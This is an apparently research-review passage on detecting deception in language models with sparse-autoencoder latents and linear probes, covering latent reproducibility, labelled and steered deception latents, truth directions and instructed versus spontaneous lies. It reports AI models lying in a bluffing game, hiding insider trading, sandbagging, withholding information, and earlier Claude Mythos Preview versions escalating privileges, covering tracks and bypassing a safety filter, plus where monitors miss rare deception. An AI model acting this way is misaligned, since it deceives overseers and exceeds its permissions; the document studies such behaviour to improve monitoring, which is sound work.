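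This also gives another explanation for the composite latents in GPT-2. Those dictionaries had only about 35 to 44 active latents on average, whatever their size, so training strongly favored combining features. Peng and colleagues expect the combined features to get separate latents in a large dictionary that allows enough latents to be active. Consistent with this, they found that the typical cosine between spelling latents for words starting with A fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in one of 131,072.

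### Why the figures differ

Peng and colleagues also trained some of the Gemini dictionaries twice from different starting weights, which allows a closer comparison with the earlier studies.

| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | Column cosine at least 0.7 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | Column cosine at least 0.7 | 87% |
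| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | Column cosine at least 0.7 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Column and encoder cosines at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Column and encoder cosines at least 0.7, same partner | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average column cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | Average column cosine | 0.79 |

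At 32,768 latents, the results for Gemini and Pythia are fairly close, especially as the Pythia test was stricter. Dictionary size therefore explains most of the gap between 92% and 42%. As the Gemini dictionaries grew from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, the share of latents that matched fell, but the number that matched rose from 3,564 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose described dictionaries as diverging with scale. The Gemini results suggest that larger dictionaries contain more repeatable latents, along with many more that aren't repeatable.

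The average score makes agreement look higher because even unrelated latents add to it. If close counterparts had an average cosine of 0.95 and unrelated pairs 0.3, a dictionary with 42% shared latents would score 0.57. It would need 80% shared latents to score 0.82. The choice of measure therefore can't explain the whole difference between the two Pythia studies. Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose and selected the most repeatable setting, which had few active latents. Paulo and Belrose's tests suggest that both choices raise agreement. The two studies also examined different parts of the model.

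The two studies still disagree about which dictionary design is more repeatable. Song and colleagues found TopK the most repeatable, while Paulo and Belrose found it less repeatable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% result to standard ReLU autoencoders, but it came from TopK autoencoders. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries were almost never active, which lowered that design's average repeatability. Neither study shows that one design is more repeatable in general.

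### Rare features and strategic deception

All three studies found that common latents are usually more repeatable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. In Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries, a randomly chosen latent that persisted was more common than a randomly chosen one that didn't 80% to 92% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found the same general pattern, but some latents without counterparts were fairly common.

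This is a problem for a monitor that looks for strategic deception. Stories about lying are common, so a latent for them could well be repeatable, but a feature for the model's own attempts to mislead someone might be active on very little ordinary text. If it were active on one token in ten million, the 500 million tokens that Song and colleagues used for training would contain only 50 examples.

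The recovery principle gives little assurance that a dictionary will find such a feature. Suppose the features missing from a dictionary together average one activation every ten tokens. Then T(m) is 0.1, so even with C = 1, the theorem covers only features active on at least 10% of tokens. A dictionary might still find a rarer feature, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Researchers could make the deception feature more common by training the autoencoder on text that contains more deception, but they would need varied examples. If every lie came from a test in which the model plays a stock trader, the deception feature would always occur with features for trading, and the theorem doesn't cover features that never occur apart.

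None of these studies reports separate results for deception latents, only averages across latents. In the nine Pythia runs, about a third of latents had no counterpart in any other run, but deception latents could be more or less stable than that. To measure their stability, researchers could choose deception latents in one run, find their partners in several others, and check whether the partners activate on the same lies, since similar directions don't guarantee similar activations.

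### Separately trained models

A company that replaces its model would also want to know whether a deception latent from the old model exists in the new one. It can't just compare directions, because two models may represent the same information along different axes.

McCann studied this with nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different random starting points. In all but the earliest layers, one version's autoencoder reconstructed another's activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation vector would. McCann then ran both versions on the same text and calculated the single rotation that brought their activation vectors closest together. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

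But good reconstruction doesn't show that the models share features. In McCann's smaller test model, random vectors with the same averages and covariances as the real activations also gave 94% to 98%. A better test is whether a latent activates on the same tokens in both models. Latents' activations in the two Pythia models had an average correlation of at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore accounts for part of the difference between the models, but a deception latent carried over by the rotation could still miss many cases it detected in the original model.

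Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on the different models had closely matching columns, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, before any rotation was applied. If the activation spaces differed by a random rotation, the columns for the same feature should be almost perpendicular. The columns may match because the autoencoders had the same starting weights and stayed close to them, since McCann's training set had only about 65,000 tokens. If so, we would learn little about the models from the matching columns.

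In a summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinize in particular the claim that the rotation is completely random, and notes that the method is untested on models with 10 billion parameters or more. McCann also predicts that rotating a steering direction would make it work better in another model, but this has not yet been tested.

Researchers can avoid the problem of different axes by comparing when latents activate. Peng and colleagues did this for their Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, whose activation vectors differ in length. Each dictionary has 131,072 latents, and about 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more across the same texts, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share to about 21%. Some of the remaining disagreement probably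 comes from the autoencoders, since even two large ones trained on the same model differ considerably.

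## What happens when features labelled as deception are tested?

A latent that reappears in every training run can still be unrelated to whether the model deceives anyone. Before relying on it, researchers have to test whether it activates when the model deceives someone and whether changing it changes the deception. These tests have produced conflicting results so far, partly because researchers choose latents in different ways and count different behaviours as deception.

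### How a latent gets its name

An automatic labeller is given only the passages that activate a latent most strongly. If those passages come from a spy novel, a report on a fraud trial and an advice column about an unfaithful husband, the label will probably be "deception".

In all three passages, a writer tells the reader that somebody lied. The language model isn't deceiving anyone while it processes them, because it is only predicting the next word of someone else's text. The latent might respond to the topic of deception, to accusations, or to characters who mislead each other. A latent for the model's own lies would be hard to recognise by this method, because ordinary text contains few such lies and the labeller would name the latent after whatever else activated it.

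The passages from ordinary text that activate a latent most strongly can't show whether it represents the topic of deception or the model's own lies, because nearly all of them describe lies. Suppose a model playing a slug in a game tells the other players, "I am a snail." The sentence doesn't mention deception, and it is false only because of the role the model received earlier. A latent for the model's own lies should activate on that sentence, while a latent for the topic should activate on "The slug lied about being a snail," which mentions deception but is true.

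Labels also summarise only the strongest activations. A monitor has to deal with weaker ones too, and these may occur on quite different text.

### Labelled latents during deception

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested labelled latents on lies that models told in Secret Agenda, a game adapted from the party game *Secret Hitler*. The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win. The model receives a ready-made transcript in which it secretly leads a minority faction that wins if the model becomes president. In the sixth round, two players ask directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, in 2 to 30 trials per model.

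The team then examined Google's Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. They searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the five latents they name, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", were inactive in most of the lying transcripts. The fifth, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

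DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation rates and no comparison with honest players, so the secrecy latent may have responded to the game's secret roles rather than to the lie. In an appendix, they describe two of the four inactive latents as "consistently flagged" without explaining whether they mean by the keyword search or by activations. They also gave Gemma transcripts from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, hid its insider trading. Gemma did not produce those lies, so a latent for its own deception should have been inactive.

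The game's full instructions mention deception several times. If the four latents were inactive on the instructions too, their labels are poor even as descriptions of text. If they were active on the instructions but inactive during the model's answer, they probably track deception as a topic.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes latents that did activate during apparent deception. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It chose latents for concepts such as deception using contrasting pairs of texts generated automatically for each concept, and added others that staff had noticed in individual transcripts. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison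 set.

Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. So even latents chosen by contrast respond to the topic as well as to the model's conduct. The threshold also guarantees some false alarms. If a company monitored 100 independent latents this way, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Accurate monitoring therefore depends heavily on the sorting and on the staff who review the remaining transcripts.

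Anthropic also examined two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It made the code disable itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it worked. In the other, the model ran a search that revealed an answer its instructions had put off limits. It submitted the answer and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion, and latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at that step. No worrying latents were active during the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had found the answer by accident.

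These latents can't have responded only to words about deception. This is clearest in a third case, where a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model wrote a workaround. Latents for secrecy and evasion activated although the text mentioned neither. But another tool, which translates activations into words, suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked getting around a check but didn't show that the model considered this wrong. A monitor that treated them as deception latents would have raised an alarm even though the model had written its plan in a comment the user could read.

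Two cover-ups are also too few to estimate how often such latents stay inactive during one. An active latent may leave the model's motive unclear. According to a blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), testers gave that model fake search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal, and the model sometimes didn't tell the user about them. A latent for withholding information could be active whether the model was protecting Anthropic or had judged the results to be fake.

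### Latents chosen by comparing activations

Researchers can avoid labels by looking for latents that activate differently on honest and deceptive answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to mark statements as true or false. They instructed the model to be truthful, instructed it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or gave no instruction about honesty. They then used public dictionaries for every layer, with about 128,000 latents each for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma, to find the latents whose average activation differed most between the truthful and deceptive instructions.

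Some of these latents turned almost fully on or off depending on the instruction. In Llama, one latent in layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, while one in layer 32 was strongly active under the deceptive instruction. The average codes for truthful and neutral instructions were close (cosine above 0.95), so merely adding an instruction about honesty doesn't explain the change.

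The wording of the prompts might explain the result. Only the deceptive prompt contained the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so a latent could be responding to those words or to the instruction to reverse the answer. The model also didn't deceive the person who had asked for wrong answers. The study didn't intervene on the latents to see whether they affected the answers, and it applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Llama to the instruction-tuned version.

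Long and colleagues' results suggest a way to test whether a latent tracks the instruction to deceive or the lie itself. On statements containing "not", Llama was right 93% of the time when told to be truthful and 32% of the time when told to deceive. If it had always reversed its truthful answer when told to deceive, it would have been right only about 7% of the time, so it seems to have given its honest answer on roughly a quarter of the statements despite the instruction. On those statements, a latent for lying should be less active than on the others, while a latent for the instruction should be equally active.

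DeLeeuw and colleagues applied a similar approach to insider trading. They gave a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts and sorted its answers by whether it made the trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or did neither. They compared activations in two Goodfire dictionaries, one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and one for the 70-billion-parameter version, each with about 65,000 latents. In both dictionaries, the answers where the model made the trade formed a separate cluster from those where it did neither. The team presents this as unlabelled activations succeeding after labelled ones had failed.

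But the clusters separate trading from refusing to trade, and a model can trade on inside information without lying to anyone. The most distinctive latents in the smaller model's dictionary are labelled as quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. An answer that makes a trade contains these things whether or not it is deceptive. To look for deception, the researchers would need to compare cases where the model later lied about the trade with cases where it admitted it.

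### Steering the latents

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, again with a dictionary from Goodfire. They used a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid political associations. They chose the latents by hand, mostly for labels related to deception, identity or secret plans, and set them to values between −1 and +1. Llama's output still included the claim that it was a snail. Turning down a latent for bananas did remove mentions of bananas from the output, so the method worked for at least one topic.

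Suppressing three latents together occasionally stopped the lie, but the answers became badly incoherent. Raising a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Raising a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced confessions that read like public apologies, an effect its label didn't suggest. The team notes that steering sometimes changed the form of the lie without preventing it.

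Llama 3.3 70B may also counteract steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that the model sometimes interrupts an off-topic answer with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returns to its task while the steering continues. In the game, its task was to win, and lying was the easiest way to do so.

Steering had a much larger effect in a study of secrecy. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked it for the word. They used transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what part of a layer computes from its input, to draw an attribution graph. This graph maps how active latents influence one another and the answer. They started from words such as "hidden" in the prompt and followed the graph to latents with labels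 about secrecy, concealment or negation. They then steered each latent and kept those for which steering changed whether the model revealed the word.

The resulting list has 112 entries but only 108 different latents, because one appears under three names and two others appear twice. Only two labels mention deception, and neither belongs to one of the ten most frequent latents, which each occurred in 55 to 95 of the 100 prompts. Six latents in layer 4 alone have the label "secret".

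Steering the ten most common latents downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret. Steering them upwards made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. Two latents, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", accounted for most of the effect. Steering just these two downwards revealed every secret, compared with an average of 46% for pairs of the other eight.

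The downward result is more convincing, because a model can't produce the secret word by becoming incoherent. Lim and colleagues counted every answer that didn't reveal the word as deceptive, so gibberish or an open refusal would have counted too. Steering was strong in both directions. Taken literally, the formula multiplied a latent's activation by 6 or by −4, although activations are normally never negative.

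The selection also made success more likely, because every latent had already changed an answer on the same kind of task. The control groups came from the same list, so the comparison shows that some secrecy latents matter more than others, but not how much unrelated latents would matter. With 28 control pairs, ranking first can't by itself give a p-value below about 0.03, so the reported value below 0.001 looks too strong. The study used one steering strength and one set of transcoders for one model, so we can't tell from it whether another dictionary would have the same two latents. Under the definitions adopted earlier, a model that says it can't share the word isn't deceiving the user.

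Anthropic found a similar problem when raising a latent's activation. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given. Lowering a latent for unsafe and risky code made the model continue the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Raising the latent also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and declined. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the act and its wrongness, so a strong activation can trigger a refusal. If deception latents work this way, they may still influence lying even when raising them doesn't increase it.

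Whether a latent appears to affect deception can also depend on the test questions. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered a model with latents for antisocial traits. The model's answers became more favourable to reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and retaliating against an insult, but no more favourable to hiding a car's defect from a buyer or letting a colleague take the blame. The paper concludes that exploitation and deception are separable. But its exploitation questions include one about letting a useful misunderstanding continue, and the answers became more favourable to that too. Counting this as deception by omission would weaken the conclusion.

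### Deception latents and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tested how steering six Goodfire latents with labels about deception or role-play affects whether Llama 3.3 70B claims to be conscious. They told the model to focus continuously on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. Suppressing any one of the latents made the model say yes more often, and amplifying it made the model say no. When they steered two to four latents at once, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the latents suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

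Berg and colleagues then applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. They suggest that the latents may belong to a general honesty axis, and that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They don't claim that the model is conscious.

The game results are evidence against a general honesty axis. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered one of the six latents, "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", in the same model. They set it to −1, beyond the −0.6 that was enough to increase claims of consciousness, and Llama still lied about being a snail. The latent clearly affects some answers, but suppressing it doesn't make the model honest in general.

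The TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence of honesty too. Repeating a misconception isn't deception, and amplifying the latents may have made the model worse at answering questions. Comparing suppressed with amplified latents doesn't show that suppression made the model more truthful than it was without steering. Steering unrelated latents equally strongly would help distinguish a change in honesty from general damage to the model.

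Another explanation is that the latents affect a denial that the model learned in training. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that training to please human raters shapes models' statements about consciousness more than the models' internal states do. With the latents amplified, some of Llama's answers even included the statement that it was denying awareness because of its training. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering had little effect on violent or sexual content, which training also discourages, and produced no claims of experience after their control prompts. These results make a general loosening of trained restrictions less likely, but they don't rule out an effect specific to trained denials of consciousness.

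A model's claims about experience could be insincere even if they don't involve deception latents. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as a performance. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. If so, the claims would not affect the deception latents. Shkolnikov makes the related point that models' explanations of their earlier answers don't provide privileged access to what caused those answers.

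Because the question was yes-or-no, suppressing the deception latents may simply have made the model more likely to say yes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether steering with other concepts has this effect. It found little bias towards yes on unrelated factual questions, but much more on absurd questions closely related to the one it was studying. The same check here would use questions about the model's present state whose correct answer is no, such as whether it is hungry. If suppressing the deception latents also made the model say yes to those, the 96% would be much weaker evidence.

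### Three explanations for a failed deception latent

When a latent labelled "deception" stays inactive during a lie, or steering it leaves the lie unchanged, there are three main explanations. The label may be wrong, and another latent may track deception under a different name. The model may have a deception feature that the dictionary has split among several latents or missed. Or the model may have no deception feature. In the snail game, for example, the lie could result from the model's representations of its role, its aim to win and what the other players want to hear, none of which is specific to deception.

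To tell these apart, researchers could collect lies and honest answers from several settings, find the detector that works best in some of these settings, and test it in the others.

| Explanation | Best single latent in the whole dictionary | Best group of latents, or a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Works in new settings | Works in new settings |
| Split or missing latent | Misses many lies | Works in new settings |
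| No such feature | Works only in some settings | Works only in some settings |

The table describes ideal results. A probe could work in new settings by detecting something that usually accompanies lying, such as an instruction to win, so the honest answers would need to be given under the same instructions as the deceptive ones. A detector could also fail because the examples were too few or too similar, even if the feature exists.

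None of the studies made this comparison. Suppressing three latents together occasionally worked, which would fit a split feature, but it also damaged the model's answers, so the result is hard to interpret. The six "secret" latents in one layer of Qwen also suggest splitting, unless they respond to different uses of the word. The inactive latents in Gemma fit all three explanations, so they are weak evidence about whether the model has a deception feature, though they are good evidence against monitoring a model by searching for the right label.

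Researchers would also need examples of deception that is the model's own. Shkolnikov argues that deception meets this standard only if the model makes its choice partly because it will mislead someone, and the deceptive aim comes from the model. The game's prompt gave the model the aim of winning, and the prompts in the studies of Llama, Gemma and Qwen asked directly for false answers or secrecy. The cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview come closest to this standard, because nobody had asked the model to hide what it had done.

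## Do different kinds of deception share one direction?

Researchers can also look for deception without a dictionary, by finding a direction that separates labelled honest and deceptive answers. If deception is a single feature with one direction, a direction found from one kind of lie should also detect the others. Tests have given mixed results, which depend heavily on which lies researchers compare.

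### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method subtracts one average from another:

d = (average vector for deceptive answers) − (average vector for honest answers)

Researchers then score a new answer by its projection onto this difference-of-means direction. Alternatively, they train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression, which finds the weights w and the offset b that best predict the labels through

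probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

A linear probe and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data, because the probe gives less weight to directions in which answers vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose deceptive answers lie one unit further than honest ones along each of two perpendicular axes, but the standard deviation within each group is three times as large along the second axis. The difference of means points halfway between the axes. For normally distributed data, the best linear classifier divides the difference along each axis by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1/9 and a direction 39 degrees from the difference of means.

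When there are fewer examples than entries in the vector, many directions separate the examples perfectly, and the one that training selects may represent something other than deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists negation, the probability of the text, deception-related scenarios and writing style among the things that earlier probes had learned instead.

The usual measure of how well a direction detects deception is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, honest answers usually score higher than deceptive ones.

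### The two-dimensional truth plane

Early studies looked for truth rather than deception. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that a classifier trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, they approximated a statement's activation vector as

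x ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both cases, but t_P reverses when the statement is negated. Plain statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions are at right angles, and a probe trained only on plain statements can't classify negated ones. By using both directions, Bürger and colleagues classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and more realistic lies with 95%.

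They point out that the same plane could instead have one truth direction for plain statements and another for negated ones. Both descriptions fit equally well, as with the psychologist's four measures. Independence and sparsity are common reasons for preferring one set of axes, but here they favour different ones. If the four types of statement are equally common, the coordinates along t_G and t_P are independent, which favours the general direction. But representing each statement with t_G and t_P takes two entries of size 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. With separate directions for plain and negated statements, it takes only one entry of 1.41, so training a sparse autoencoder would favour those.

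Bürger and colleagues chose t_G and t_P because numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate only along t_G. This is useful evidence from outside the original data, but a sparse autoencoder might still not learn t_G. If the autoencoder were limited to two axes, t_G would have the lower sparsity penalty only when such comparisons made up more than 59% of the statements.

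The results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane seems to be a transitional stage in the model's processing. The truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers, so there may be no single best layer for a truth direction.

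### From false statements to strategic deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether a statement was true. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, gave it the same factual statements in both cases, and trained a probe to tell which instruction it had received. Leaving out the last five tokens of each statement makes it harder for the probe to rely on whether the statement is true.

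The probe also worked when models hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results as AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and says the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These results were strong early evidence for a shared direction, although the probe sometimes flagged honest answers.

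Tests on more kinds of lie were less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues wrote training instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets from Gemma 2 9B. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates the benefit because the researchers picked after seeing the results. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so at least some of the differences between probes are real.

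The scores from six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85, so the probes don't represent 16 unrelated directions. The probe for counterfeiting was in a group of its own.

Some failures suggest that the original probe had learned to detect departures from an expected role. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The original probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies classified it correctly.

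### Pooling different kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general direction may exist even if a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another, because training on one kind may not be enough to find it. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well among these subjects but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

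This shows that one direction can detect every kind of lie in the training data, but not that the model has one deception feature. Suppose nine kinds of lie have nine mutually perpendicular directions. Their average has a cosine of 1/3 with each, so it can separate lies from honest answers if activations vary little along it for other reasons. Ying and colleagues also extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each detected lies well across all the subjects and kinds of lie. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist, and suggest that the general directions a probe finds may be combinations of specific ones.

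A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data. Al Zami and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, using the Liars' Bench datasets and a set of instructed statements. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out. So the different kinds of lie share something a probe can use, but it doesn't work equally well for all of them.

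The hardest dataset contains lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A standard probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe built the same way at layer 40 reached 0.94 but caught none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The 0.94 could also be misleading, because checking whether the reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

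Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Difference-of-means directions from deceptive and honest role-play scored about 0.72, within the range for random directions, which reached 0.733. A direction based on the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer scored 0.793. This knowledge direction also worked in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not on a small test with Gemma. Detecting these lies may require measuring whether the model can answer the question as well as whether it is behaving deceptively.

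Two other studies give more support to a shared direction. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on role-play lies in one model family detected lies from a bluffing game in another. To compare models with different axes, it described each activation vector by its cosines with 48 shared reference examples. Rotating the whole space doesn't change these cosines. A probe trained on English lies also detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. But the bluffing game instructed the model to make the user believe something false, so the shared signal could partly come from an instruction to mislead. Controls for text length also gave mixed results across model families.

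In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on falsehoods about the context detected falsehoods about the model itself, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. On eight models with hidden goals, one type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, about the same as a score based on the model's own report of whether it had been truthful.

### Lies with and without an instruction

Many deception datasets use prompts that instruct the model to lie, but a monitor has to detect lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote scenarios that gave the model a fact and then asked about it. The instructed version told the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit information. The spontaneous version gave it only a reason to deceive. In one example,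 the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury will bring heavy fines and an order to stop work.

Luikham labelled the instructed answers by their instructions and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the spontaneous ones. A human who checked 120 responses agreed with this judge 85% of the time on whether fabrication was present and 82% of the time on omission.

The best probes used layer 35. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers.

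| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception therefore transferred better. The difference was much larger when probes also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. Probes trained on spontaneous answers recognised all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed answers recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although they classified honest answers almost perfectly. The probes trained on instructed answers may have learned signs of the instruction itself. Luikham suggests that training on spontaneous deception worked better because such deception leaves subtler traces, or because its noisier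 labels kept the probes from relying on details of one setting.

The instructed directions usually worked better for steering. Luikham took difference-of-means directions from the last token of the prompt and added or subtracted them in layers 19 to 32. The judge rated the deception in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Prompts and kind of deception | Change | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
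|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | Add | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | Add | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | Add | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest, omission | Add | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| Spontaneous, fabrication | Subtract | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous, omission | Subtract | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Told to fabricate | Subtract | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
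| Told to omit | Subtract | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Both exceptions were omissions on spontaneous prompts. Because the model rarely fabricated spontaneously, Luikham also looked at the few scenarios where it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of those answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made an average of 35% honest.

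Over the response tokens at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. The chance level was 0.011 (1/√8,192), the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in 8,192 dimensions. This level is easy to exceed because activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. If they varied equally along only 100, the typical cosine would be 0.1. A stricter comparison would use differences unrelated to deception, such as those between long and short answers from the same scenarios.

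At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, and a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. Yet directions from that position worked best for steering. Directions that are almost perpendicular may therefore have similar effects on behaviour, although the cosines come from layer 35 and the steering used earlier layers. A direction that researchers can read is also not necessarily one the model uses.

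### What a cosine of 0.5 means

Let u and v be the instructed and spontaneous directions, each of length 1, with a cosine of exactly 0.5. Let s point along their sum and c along their difference. Then

u = 0.87s + 0.5c

v = 0.87s − 0.5c

A cosine of 0.5 between u, the direction for instructed deception, and v, the direction for spontaneous deception, is consistent with three descriptions. In the first, there is a shared deception direction and a second direction that contrasts instructed with spontaneous lies. In the second, u and v are separate features 60 degrees apart, like the correlated factors of an oblique rotation, and there is no general deception feature. In the third, v is the sum of 0.5 times u and 0.87 times a unit vector orthogonal to u.

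A shared feature might not lie in the plane of u and v. Suppose each kind of deception combines 0.71 of a general direction g with 0.71 of a direction specific to that kind, and that these specific directions are perpendicular to g and to each other. Any two kinds then have a cosine of 0.5, but s has a cosine of only 0.82 with g because it also includes part of each specific direction. Averaging ten kinds would raise this to 0.95.

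The shared direction moves when researchers add another kind of deception to the average. If the new kind is perpendicular to both u and v, the average turns by 30 degrees. Its cosine with u and v falls from 0.87 to 0.75, and its cosine with the new kind is only 0.5. Similarly, a general factor in psychology depends on which tests are included.

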